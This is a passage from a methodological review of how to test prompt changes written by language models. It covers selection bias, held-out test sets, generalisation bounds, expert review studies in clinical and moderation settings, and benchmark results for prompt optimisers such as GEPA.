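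*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes comparisons on 20 cases. In one, changing the prompt altered none of the 20 outcomes, but the 95% interval for the difference still ran from −16 to +16 points. In another, Claude Fable 5.1 correctly rejected 15 of 20 flawed problems with one prompt and 18 with the other. Switching to the second prompt fixed four failures and introduced one (*p* = 0.38), and the interval for the difference ran from −7 to +37 points.

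A developer learns very little from finding "no significant regression" in such a small test. The proper way to argue that a fix is harmless is an equivalence test, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses. The developer decides beforehand how much harm is tolerable, and the fix passes only if the data rule out anything worse. With a tolerance of 5% and only 20 cases, a fix would fail even if none of the cases showed any harm.

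### Choosing the best of several proposals

Now suppose that a proposing model writes eight fixes instead of one, and that none of them changes the target model's true accuracy of 70%. The developer tests each fix on 25 cases and keeps the one with the highest score.

If eight proposed fixes each have a true success rate of 70% and are each tested on 25 cases, the standard error of each score, which measures its typical deviation from the true rate, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 25), or about 9.2 points. If the eight scores are independent, the highest will on average be 1.42 standard errors, or about 13 points, above the true rate. The winning fix will therefore score around 83% in the test but succeed in 70% of cases in use. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. The expected excess is 6.5 points with 100 cases and about 3 with 400.

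Picking the best of eight proposals first also invalidates the ordinary *p*-value, because even if all eight are useless, there are eight chances for one to do well by luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this with Holm's method, which requires the smallest of eight *p*-values to be below 0.05/8, or about 0.006. By that standard, a result of 15 cases fixed and 3 broken is no longer significant.

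In practice the scores are not independent, because the proposals are rewrites of one prompt and are tested on the same cases. With two unrelated prompts of 70% accuracy, one would pass and the other fail on 42% of cases. Rewrites usually differ on far fewer, since an easy case is easy for all of them. If each pair of the eight proposals differs on only 10% of cases, the winner's expected excess falls from 13 points to about 6. But if the old prompt did unusually badly on these 25 cases by chance, all eight proposals may seem to improve on it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

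Hu and Tang extend the calculation to proposals that really differ in quality. In their model, the expected overstatement of the winner's gain on fresh cases is:

*κ* × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

Here *e* is the standard error specific to each proposal, *s* is the spread of the proposals' true effects, and *κ* depends on the number of proposals (1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight, 1.77 for sixteen). When *s* is zero, the formula reduces to the calculation for useless proposals. When *s* is much larger than *e*, the overstatement is small, because the winner probably won because its true effect was larger.

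The overstatement gets worse if most proposals are harmful and the developer accepts only those that score higher than the old prompt. If a proposal is truly 9 points worse and the standard error of the comparison is also 9 points, the developer will accept it about 16% of the time. In those cases, it will score nearly 5 points better than the old prompt on average. Harmful proposals were common in Hu and Tang's experiments, in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones improved on the instruction they replaced.

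Hu and Tang also measured the effect in GEPA, the prompt optimiser, on three tasks. With 16 validation cases, the gains estimated from its validation scores were far from the gains on 600 new cases.

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation cases | Gain on 600 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type of answer) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
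| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation cases, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. The larger set made the reported gain more accurate but did not lead GEPA to better prompts, perhaps because the smaller set left budget for about ten times as many rewrites. A small set can therefore be enough to find a good prompt even if it can't reliably measure how good that prompt is.

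### Separate cases for writing, choosing and testing

The standard protection is a third set of cases, separate from the two that a method like GEPA uses to write prompts and to choose between them. The developer sets it aside at the start and doesn't use it until the choice is final. Only the score on this set estimates how well the fix will perform in use.

Mitra and Mahmud deliberately broke this rule. Accuracy on the test cases was 95.3% when they included those cases in the feedback to the proposing model, and 73.4% when they withheld them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving and found that only 60% reported results on tasks that had not been used to select changes.

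A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If a developer checks the final test, dislikes the result, revises the prompt and checks again, they are using the test set to choose a prompt, and each further check favours prompts that happen to suit those cases. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the score on a reused set of 16 cases exceeded accuracy on new cases by 7.6 points in the first three rounds and by 13.6 points after round ten, adjusted for how the original instruction did on the same cases. With 256 cases, the excess after round ten was only 1.7 points. Overfitting can in theory be much worse, but Chen and colleagues note that studies of ImageNet and Kaggle, where many teams reuse the same test data, found less of it than the worst case.

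*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) tries to reduce false acceptances with a stricter test. The new prompt starts with a score of 1, which is multiplied by 1.5 for each recovery (a case only the new prompt gets right) and halved for each regression (a case only the old prompt gets right). The test accepts the new prompt if its score reaches 20, which eight recoveries in a row are enough to achieve. If the new prompt is no better than the old one, the chance of its score ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

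Shawn tested this on small models in a setting where no real improvement was possible. Keeping every prompt that raised the score produced 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them worthless, while PACE accepted almost none. The 5% limit applies to each proposal separately, so a run with 100 useless proposals could still accept about five. The limit also assumes that each proposal is fixed in advance and tested on fresh cases. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several proposals first, or reusing the cases, removes the guarantee.

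Strict gates can also reject too many real improvements. This happened when Hu and Tang required a significant McNemar test on 16 cases. Their final prompts for TREC were 7.4 points worse for one model and 12.3 points worse for another than when they accepted any change that raised the score. A strict gate makes most sense for a system that already works well, where accepting a bad change would do more harm than missing a good one.

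Hu and Tang recommend reporting progress on a small audit set that is never used for selection. Running the original and final prompts on 64 such cases removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points for runs that had used 16 cases for selection. That error is still too large to confirm a modest improvement.

If cases are scarce, a developer can use one set for both choosing and testing, as long as no case is used for both in the same calculation. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first freeze a shortlist of prompts, then randomly split a separate pool of cases many times. In each split, they use one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure the result. They then average the results over the splits. This estimates how well the rule for choosing works, rather than how good one particular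 winner is.

### Guarantees that need no separate test set

Learning theory offers another approach. A *generalisation bound* is an upper limit on the error rate on new cases, calculated from the error on the cases used to make the prompt. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use a family of bounds called PAC-Bayes. For a single prompt, the basic version is:

true error ≤ observed error + √[(ln(1/*P*) + ln(*m*/*δ*)) / (2*m*)]

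Here *m* is the number of cases, and the bound holds with probability 1 − *δ*. *P* is the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the prompt before it is given any of the cases. The penalty is larger when *P* is lower, so a long, peculiar prompt is penalised more than a short, natural one. There are so many possible long, peculiar prompts that a search could easily find one that fits the cases by luck.

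Madras and colleagues tested the idea on a single task, identifying hate speech in online comments, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and between 150 and 300 cases. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" has ln(1/*P*) of 17.4 when the language model first reads a one-sentence description of the task. With 160 cases and 90% confidence, the formula adds 28 percentage points to the prompt's observed error. A longer prompt, which lists grounds such as race and religion and mentions intent to cause harm, has ln(1/*P*) of 83.3, and the formula adds 53 points.

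A variant of the formula gave an upper bound of 46.8% on the short prompt's error rate, which was 11.2% on separate test cases. Without the description of the task, the best bound was 88.2%. For the longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, the bound was above 100% and therefore uninformative.

Madras and colleagues acknowledge that 46.8% is not low enough to be useful, although earlier methods often gave no information with so few cases. The bound also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same population as future ones. Conversations that an expert picked because they went wrong do not meet that condition. In addition, the description behind *P* must not draw on the cases used to measure the error. Under Madras and colleagues' main theorem, a developer can learn the description from data, but only by setting some cases aside for that purpose.

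Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, that the number of cases must grow roughly in proportion to the length of the prompt for performance to carry over to new cases. Both results suggest caution about repairs that keep adding specific rules, as GEPA's instructions encourage. For an actual decision, however, a test on new cases is far more informative than a bound. If a prompt gets 13% of 160 new cases wrong, its true error rate is probably within about 5 percentage points of 13%.

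### Which cases to rerun after an edit

Running every old case after every edit can be expensive, especially for agents that take many steps. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, propose running a few cases first and using the results to decide where to look more closely. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the old system on all the cases and calculate ten measures of its behaviour from the logs, such as the share of steps spent on testing.
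2. Sort the cases into small groups in which the system behaves similarly and either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.
3. After the edit, run between one and four cases from each group.
4. Rank the groups by how likely they are to have got worse, based on changes in the success rate and in the behaviour.
5. Run the remaining cases from the top of the list until the budget is used up.

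Muse and colleagues tested CASPER on 500 software problems with two prompt changes and two model changes. One of the new prompts raised the share of problems solved from 37.8% to 62.4%, but performance fell on 12 of the 60 groups of problems. CASPER found such groups sooner than testing in random order did, for all four changes and at every budget they tried.

A random order is a weak baseline, though. A group in which every case already failed cannot get worse, so skipping those groups would also have helped. Muse and colleagues counted a group as worse if its failure rate rose at all, and in a group of five to nineteen cases, one unlucky run can raise it. The method would need changes for a chatbot, since one of its measures compares the files the agent edited with those in a known correct solution.

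More simply, the clinic could always rerun the conversations where a mistake would be dangerous and those closest to the edited instruction, such as the questions about sunscreen and warts. These cases are good for finding regressions, but they would give a biased estimate of how common regressions are. To estimate that rate, the clinic would also need a random sample of ordinary conversations that the old prompt handled correctly.

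## Studies that begin with expert review

In the clinic example, a dermatologist found the fault, a model wrote the new instruction, and the dermatologist checked the chatbot's replies in new conversations. Published studies rarely include all three steps. Usually the researchers write the fix themselves, and if they test it at all, they use the cases that exposed the fault.

### From clinicians' ratings to changes in a prompt

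Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, asked clinicians to review a chatbot for people aged 14 to 29. It guides users through a session of behavioural activation, a treatment in which patients plan activities likely to improve their mood. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a long system prompt that divided the session into seven phases. GPT-4o also played the patients, because testing an unevaluated chatbot on depressed young people would have raised ethical problems.

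Ten clinicians, two licensed psychotherapists and eight trainees, read 48 complete sessions. They rated 14 parts of the treatment from 0 to 6, where 3 counts as satisfactory, and the average was 4.03. Only the explanation of positive reinforcement (using rewards to encourage an activity) fell below 3, at 2.92. The clinicians also commented on what the chatbot could have done better. For example, it had accepted an evening nap as an activity without checking whether one was appropriate.

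The researchers, without help from a model, turned the ratings and comments into four kinds of change to the system prompt.

| Fault | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| The chatbot often explained positive reinforcement badly | Replace the general instruction to explain it with three steps, ending with a check that the patient has understood |
| Its advice on tracking mood was vague | Supply a fixed form for noting each activity and the mood before and after it |
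| It did not check whether activities and rewards were suitable | Add rules for risky choices, such as suggesting an alternative when a patient picks food as a reward |
| In two sessions it answered a stream of general or sceptical questions and lost track of the treatment | Acknowledge such a question briefly, then return to the plan |

Kuhlmeier and colleagues have not yet tested any of these changes. The third would need more work in any case. The clinicians complained that the chatbot didn't judge whether a plan made sense for the patient, but the sample rule covers only food, so the chatbot could follow it and still approve the evening nap.

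Expert review can also miss faults that the test sessions don't trigger. The clinicians gave 44 of the 48 sessions the top mark for safety, but the chatbot never had to use its crisis instructions. The researchers had written some of the simulated patients as suicidal, yet none of them mentioned suicidal thoughts. The clinicians also found the patients much too compliant and rated the difficulty of the sessions at only 1.23 out of 6.

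### Retests on the cases that exposed the faults

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deficiencies in clinical reasoning of LLMs in low back pain management*, also tested their fix. Five models each answered 30 questions about back pain three times, in Chinese. Three rehabilitation specialists rated the 450 answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, practicality, readability and safety, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Two clinical coders then classified what was wrong with the 141 answers that scored 3 or lower on any of these criteria.

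The models failed in different ways. Most of the poor answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o had too much jargon or too little detail. DeepSeek-V2.5 gave 51 poor answers, more than any other model. Eight of them lacked a safety warning and six contained factual errors.

The researchers wrote a single addition to the prompt, instructing the model to check and state all safety precautions, base medical claims on evidence, disclose uncertainty and give details that the reader could act on. They tested it on seven questions that had drawn especially poor answers, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, the best and worst models overall. Each model answered each question once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The specialists then rated the 28 answers in random order, without knowing which prompt had produced them.

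DeepSeek's average safety score rose from 3.33 to 4.24, and its completeness score from 2.91 to 3.76. GPT-4o improved significantly on every measure except safety, where it gained only 0.19 points.

This comparison is better than most because both sets of answers were new, so the gain doesn't just come from replacing unlucky first-round answers. But the seven questions came from the same pool of errors that the researchers had used to write the fix, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge is circular. The addition also included instructions to provide much of what the specialists were scoring. The *p*-values for DeepSeek are below 0.001, but they come from 84 ratings of answers to only seven questions. The paper also reports a standardised effect size for each model on each of the five qualities, and all ten 95% intervals include zero.

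Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language*, tested six successive fixes on one set of cases. Three experts from the research team labelled 248 Reddit comments and thread titles by whether each targeted a person or group, and their majority vote was the standard for judging ChatGPT's answers.

The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With the original prompt, ChatGPT and the experts gave the same label in 72% of cases. Given how often each of them used each label, they would have agreed in 52% of cases by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.4.

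People wrote all six new versions. In the table, a false alarm is a text that only ChatGPT labelled as targeting, and a miss is one that only the experts labelled that way.

| Version | Main change | False alarms | Misses | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 61 | 9 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Two labels instead of three, and GPT-4 instead of an older model | 37 | 9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | Instructions as numbered steps | 37 | 10 | 0.61 |
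| 3 | Asks whether the text clearly targets or attacks someone | 27 | 16 | 0.65 |
| 4 | GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 | 16 | 41 | 0.54 |
| 5 | GPT-4 again, with less random output | 27 | 16 | 0.65 |
| 6 | Output as predictable as the settings allow | 27 | 14 | 0.66 |

Almost all of the gain came from version 1, which changed both the labels and the model, so the experiment can't separate their effects. None of the versions caught more than a few of the attacks the original had missed, and most missed more attacks overall than the original did. Version 3 improved kappa by removing ten false alarms, but it also missed six more attacks, which might make it worse for a website that wants to catch abuse. Version 4 used the same prompt as version 3 with a newer model, and the misses rose from 16 to 41.

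The experts' labels both guided the rewriting and measured its success, so the final 0.66 is probably somewhat too high. Barbarestani and colleagues also ran version 6 on all 2,637 texts in their collection and got a kappa of 0.516. However, that larger set had labels from crowd workers instead of experts, and it included the original 248 texts. There was also no kappa for the original prompt on this set, so the result cannot show whether the improvement carried over to new cases.

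An older and much smaller project did use new cases, and a model helped to write the fix. In *Will ChatGPT's Free Language Editing Service Level the Playing Field* (Lingard, Chandritilake and colleagues, 2023), the writing scholar Lingard and six researchers whose native language is not English had the free version of ChatGPT edit paragraphs from their draft papers and explain its edits. Lingard found that it often replaced words with synonyms and left the most tangled sentences alone. In one sentence it made ten changes but listed only two. It also described some edits as "for conciseness" when they had made the text longer.

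After two rounds, Lingard showed ChatGPT the earlier paragraphs and asked it how to change the prompt to avoid these errors. Four of the researchers then each tried the revised prompt on a new paragraph. ChatGPT now made a few edits to paragraph structure, as instructed, but not consistently, and its explanations were still vague and incomplete. The test was tiny and the model is now several generations old, but Lingard and colleagues followed nearly the same steps as the invented clinic, and the main faults remained.

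### Disagreement among experts

These studies treat the experts' verdict as the standard, but experts disagree. In the depression study, only one reader rated each session at first, and an additional therapist then rated 18 of the sessions again. The two average scores for a session typically differed by 0.68 points. Kuhlmeier and colleagues suggest repeating the same simulated sessions after a change to the prompt and having experts rate them again. If different readers rated the two versions, an apparent gain of half a point could simply mean that the second reader was more lenient. The same person should therefore rate both versions without knowing which is which, as in the back pain study.

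The three experts in the Reddit study had a kappa of only 0.58 on whether a comment targeted someone. Labels produced with the final prompt had a kappa of 0.66 with the experts' majority vote. Further rewriting might only have fitted the prompt to these three people's preferences.

An expert's note can also be wrong, and a model may accept it anyway. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested five models on 1,989 decisions in medicine, science and law. After answering, each model was shown disagreement and could revise its answer. When the disagreement was labelled as coming from an expert in the field, accuracy fell by as much as 16.1 points. Compared with anonymous disagreement, the expert label changed accuracy by anywhere from a 5.2-point loss to a 2.4-point gain, so the disagreement itself probably caused most of the largest drop. Tang and Lin studied single answers,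 but a model proposing fixes might defer to a mistaken reviewer in the same way, and the mistake would then enter a prompt that affects every later conversation.

### Whether models could have found the defects unaided

Expert time is scarce, so a developer may ask whether a model could find the same faults by itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by planting errors in 500 answers to difficult questions, many about programming and mathematics. A model made four faulty copies of each answer, each with a different kind of error. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database became one to delete all accounts.

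Google's Gemini 3 Flash then tried to improve each faulty answer. It fixed 86.3% of the errors with no further information and 95.6% with a comment that explained the correction. On a smaller sample, a comment that said only that the answer was wrong raised the figure to 89.7%. Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, gained more than 30 percentage points from the full comment.

The researchers also used 1,000 comments that ordinary users had made in real conversations. With these comments, Gemini's success rate rose from 70% to 89%. These results are less reliable than those for the planted errors, because the model that graded the fixes agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81).

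So most of the planted errors did not need a reviewer. But neither set of comments came from experts, and each planted error had a definite correction. By contrast, the answer to a clinician's objection to an evening nap depends on the patient and on clinical experience, and the transcript may contain neither. A model may well do worse on such defects, which the experiment did not include.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that comparing answers with a judge model can understate the value of a reviewer's comment. In 205 of the 2,000 planted cases, Gemini fixed the error with the comment but not without it. When a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two answers, it chose the corrected one in only 54.6% of these cases and 34% of the equivalent cases from real conversations.

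The same judge almost always preferred an original answer to a copy that differed only by a planted error. It did much worse when the two answers also differed in style. Revisions made without a comment contained a larger share of stylistic changes, and the judge seems to have favoured those changes.

The judge also tended to struggle with the same errors as the model making the repairs. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers from the smaller model, with one correct answer in each pair. It chose the correct answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the original error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the comment. As models improve, they will probably need a reviewer for fewer errors. But the errors that remain may be ones that a judge model of similar ability also overlooks, so a team that relies on such a judge could wrongly conclude that its experts add nothing.

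### Noticing an error and naming its cause

Even when a model correctly flags an output as faulty, it may not be able to tell what is wrong. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, using business questions such as how many customers would leave if complaints fell by half. A model translated each question into a specification, a structured text with separate fields for details such as the goal, the limits and the part of the data to use. A program then turned the specification into an interactive chart.

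Three models each wrote a specification for each of 405 questions, producing 1,215 specifications. Two people compared each specification with the question's intended meaning and found 578 faulty. Most of the faulty ones still produced a working chart. In one case, the question asked for a score to rise *by* 0.5, but the specification set the score *to* 0.5.

Models asked whether a specification contained an error were right 64% of the time. This is a weak result, because people had found errors in only 44% of the specifications, so a model that never reported an error would have been right 56% of the time. The models did worse at naming the type of error. Their agreement with people was only 0.23 to 0.25 on the kappa scale, and they reported errors 3 to 23 times as often as people did.

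Gathani and colleagues therefore had a person identify the type of error and had the model that wrote the specification repair it. The repair prompt contained a description of the error, a short instruction for fixing it, and two or three examples of faulty specifications with their corrections. These repairs reduced the number of faulty specifications from 578 to 238 and raised the share of correct ones from 52% to 80%.

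Some repairs introduced a new type of error because a model told to correct one field sometimes also changed the fields around it. *Seq@K* (2026), a study of models that revise their work after each round of feedback, reports a similar problem. Some revisions addressed all the feedback but failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the person's diagnosis, because the repair prompts also contained worked examples and no model made repairs without a named error for comparison. The people checked the repairs on the same specifications. Each repair corrected a single output and left the instructions that had produced the error unchanged, so the model could make the same mistake on the next question.

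People also made mistakes. In 119 cases from an earlier step, models and people disagreed about what type of question was being asked, and the models were right in 17.

Models can already correct many errors that have a clear right answer. Experts are therefore most useful for deciding what counts as good enough in a particular setting, which failures are serious, and what is missing from an output when nothing in the text reveals the omission. Someone who understands the task can also describe the cause of a failure precisely enough for a model to act on it. In the specification study, this required familiarity with the format more than professional expertise.

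### What a written criterion leaves out

An expert cannot read every output, so developers often turn the expert's judgement into written criteria for a judge model. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study of this process at a private American university. Szymanski joined a team of three developers building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre.

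Some of the experts' knowledge was lost before any criteria were written. The team first hoped to record real consultations, but recording could have damaged the trust between consultants and lecturers. Staged conversations produced too little material. The developers then built a simulated lecturer, and 18 experts typed advice to it in more than 130 conversations. The experts found the work repetitive and felt that short written replies did not fully convey their reasoning. One pointed out that lecturers sometimes arrive in a vulnerable state and need help that won't endanger their careers, and that kind of care is hard to express as a score.

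The developers drafted criteria from online guides to good practice, but found these criteria too generic. They then held three workshops, each with two experts. The experts revised the draft and compared their own opinions of the chatbot's replies with a judge model's scores. These often differed, so the experts clarified the wording of the criteria, adjusted the scales and added context.

The experts' written standards changed as they reviewed actual replies. A reviewer whose labels are used to test a fix may therefore have marked the first transcripts by a different standard from the last. Reviewing the early transcripts again would reveal this. In the workshops, the experts could not see how a new wording changed the judge's scores, so they made only small edits. Some also had trouble remembering that they were assessing the criteria, not the chatbot. One said, "It took me a minute to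 figure out what we were actually doing."

The team then asked experts to rate whole conversations against the finished criteria, but this proved too tedious. The developers took over, reasoning that they now had a fair idea of what the experts would say. They also adjusted the judge model's prompt until its rankings came closer to those of the experts and developers. The final scores were thus several steps removed from an expert reading a conversation. (One company described later uses its reviewers' daily corrections as labels, and in a deployed system also described later, labels derived from reviewers' comments were faulty.)

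The developers also dropped criteria that did not separate the models they were comparing. The technical lead explained, "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important." That is reasonable for choosing between two models, but risky for testing a fix. If every reply currently protects a lecturer's confidentiality, a criterion about confidentiality looks useless, but without it testers might not notice when a new prompt causes a breach.

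Szymanski and colleagues observed only one team and did not measure how much these steps changed the verdicts. A developer could measure this by having an expert rate a random sample of conversations without using the criteria, then comparing those ratings with the judge's scores.

### No blind comparison of rival proposals

A limited search found no study in which experts identified defects, several models proposed fixes for those same defects, and experts then compared the results blind. The closest studies each cover some of these steps.

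| Study | Who found the defects | Who wrote the fix | Test on new cases | Blind comparison by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhlmeier and colleagues | Ten clinicians, in 48 sessions | Researchers | No test yet | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Three specialists and two coders, in 450 answers | Researchers | No, seven earlier questions | Yes, of the old and new prompts |
| Barbarestani and colleagues | Three researchers, in 248 texts | Researchers | Only against crowd workers' labels | No |
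| Lingard and colleagues | A writing scholar and six researchers, in 17 paragraphs overall | The writing scholar, with ChatGPT's help | Yes, four paragraphs | No |
| Gathani and colleagues | Two coders, in 1,215 specifications | The model, after a person named the error | No, the same specifications | No |

The back pain study would need only a few changes to fill the gap. Several models could each write an addition to the prompt from the coders' notes, with some of the 30 questions withheld. The specialists would then rate answers to the withheld questions in random order, including answers produced with each model's addition, the researchers' own addition, and the old prompt. This would show whether any model's fix was better than no change, and whether it was better than the researchers' fix.

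## Benchmark experiments on new cases, new tasks and other models

Expert review is slow, so most experiments with model-written fixes use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers or fixed scoring rules. A program can score thousands of outputs, so researchers can set aside many cases for a final test. They can also try the finished prompt on harder tasks and on other models.

### Fixes and breakages, case by case

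Mitra and Mahmud had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, and counted the recoveries and regressions for each edit. They used five benchmarks: yes-or-no questions about hearsay in US evidence law, MMLU exam questions in six subjects, and IFBench, AIME and PUPA, which GEPA's developers also used.

GPT-5 could rewrite each prompt up to three times. From the second rewrite on, it received a list of every case that its previous rewrite had fixed or broken. Each rewrite became the starting point for the next, even if the score had fallen. The system returned the version with the highest validation score, except in eight runs, where it returned the last version.

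Seventeen of 19 runs ended with an edited prompt. These prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation cases and 5.2 points on new test cases, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Some loss is normal, because most of the prompts were chosen partly using the validation cases, and GPT-5 also saw which of those cases its edits had changed.

| Task | Target model | Validation gain | Test gain | Fixed in test | Broken in test |
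|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA (privacy) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 23.3 | 26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| PUPA (privacy) | GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 | 10.5 | 7 | 3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 14.3 | 23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 | 4.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 20.0 | 2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| AIME (mathematics) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
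| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 5.5 | 2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.7 | 2.3 | 17 | 8 |

In total, the edits fixed 101 test cases and broke 59. Only two of the nine results pass the sign test described earlier: one on PUPA (10 fixed, none broken) and one on IFBench (12 fixed, 2 broken).

In the hearsay task, average accuracy on the test cases barely changed, even though many individual answers did. The original prompt contained only an instruction to decide whether the statement was hearsay. GPT-5 replaced this with a six-step procedure that includes checking whether someone made the statement out of court and what it is supposed to prove. With GPT-4.1 Mini, validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%. On the 49 test cases, correct answers rose only from 35 to 36, although 13 answers changed. With GPT-4o-mini, 17 answers changed and the number correct fell by one.

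Random variation probably explains only a small part of this churn. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 IFBench test cases, one outcome differed, while the edited prompt for the same model changed ten. But they checked this on very few tasks.

GPT-5's rewrites often did damage even on the training cases, for which it had the correct answers. Outside MMLU, nine of its 20 rewrites broke more of these cases than they fixed. Mitra and Mahmud also tested whether giving the proposing model the list of fixed and broken cases helped, using the hearsay task and GPT-4o-mini. Each rewrite changed the result on an average of 3.1 training cases with the list and 5.2 without it. The net gain on the training cases was about the same, and test accuracy fell by more than five points either way.

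The test with leaked cases mentioned earlier used a previous version of this system. The original prompt got 44 of 64 hearsay cases right. The rewritten prompt got 47 right when GPT-5 had not seen those cases, a gain of three, and 61 when it had, a gain of 17.

Mitra and Mahmud ran each configuration only once, with 30 to 66 test cases per task and a single proposing model, so any one result could easily reverse in a second run. However, the high churn appears in nearly every row of the table.

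### A larger test on unseen topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used 500 test tasks on topics deliberately kept out of the search for a better prompt. The agent answers questions from a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. One part of it plans and writes, another part searches, and GPT-5.4 ran both. GEPA edited the prompts for both parts, using GPT-5.5 to propose the edits and 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks to develop them.

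A wrong answer scored 0. A correct answer could score up to 1, depending mainly on whether the cited pages existed, dealt with the claim and supported it. Judge models assessed the last two criteria. In a blind check of 45 citations, one of the researchers agreed with the judge 80% of the time about whether a page supported the claim.

The average test score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, and the 95% interval for the gain ran from 0.051 to 0.107. Two further searches with different random seeds produced gains of 0.130 and 0.112. These results are strong evidence that a model-written change can help on topics that were neither shown to the proposing model nor used in the selection step.

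Even so, the first search worsened results on 147 of the 500 tasks while improving them on 287. Most of the losses were in correctness. One new rule required the answer at the start of the report. This sometimes led the agent to commit to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged, which would be worrying in a medical chatbot.

The gain on the 24 validation tasks had been 0.202, more than two and a half times the gain on the test. Lumer and colleagues think the gap came mostly from picking a winner on a few cases with a noisy judge. Nearly half the words in the winning prompts were a list of training questions with their answers, but the list could hardly have inflated the validation scores, because the validation tasks covered different topics. It did not help much even on the training questions, where the new prompts gained 0.090, about as much as on unseen topics. The agent already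 answered 92% of the training questions correctly, so the list could add little, and some of its entries contradicted the benchmark's own answers.

They also varied the feedback. Normally, the feedback showed GPT-5.5 which citations had failed and why. When it received only a single number for each task, the average gain on 120 unseen tasks fell from 0.075 to −0.021. Melcer and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant harm from marking wrong answers as right. The results may differ because the feedback here named the type of fault, such as a dead link or an unsupported claim, as an expert's note often does. The result could still be partly luck, because they ran only two searches for each kind of feedback.

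Finally, Lumer and colleagues deleted the list of answers from the optimised prompts and kept the general rules, such as one claim per citation. On 100 tasks, the original prompts scored 0.684, the shortened ones 0.731 and the full optimised ones 0.767. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own. They call the shortened version hand-written, but they made it by cutting down the optimised prompts, so it doesn't show that a person would have thought of the same rules.

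### When rewriting gains nothing

Other experiments found no improvement, or found it only on some tasks. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA and SkillOpt on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposing model. SkillOpt makes small edits to a separate page of advice and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a set of selection cases. Both methods started from a one-line instruction. For comparison, a person wrote a prompt for each task.

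The tests used 500 questions from HotpotQA, scored by how closely the words of the reply matched the correct answer, and 250 mathematics problems from MATH-500, scored as right or wrong.

| Task | Target model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Person's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
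| MATH-500 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line prompt. For Qwen, GEPA returned that prompt unchanged, and SkillOpt did worse. One of SkillOpt's edits raised Qwen's score by 15.6 points on 100 selection questions, but the finished advice lowered the test score by 3.2 points. An earlier run of the same procedure produced different advice and lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so the size of the drop depended on which edits the search found.

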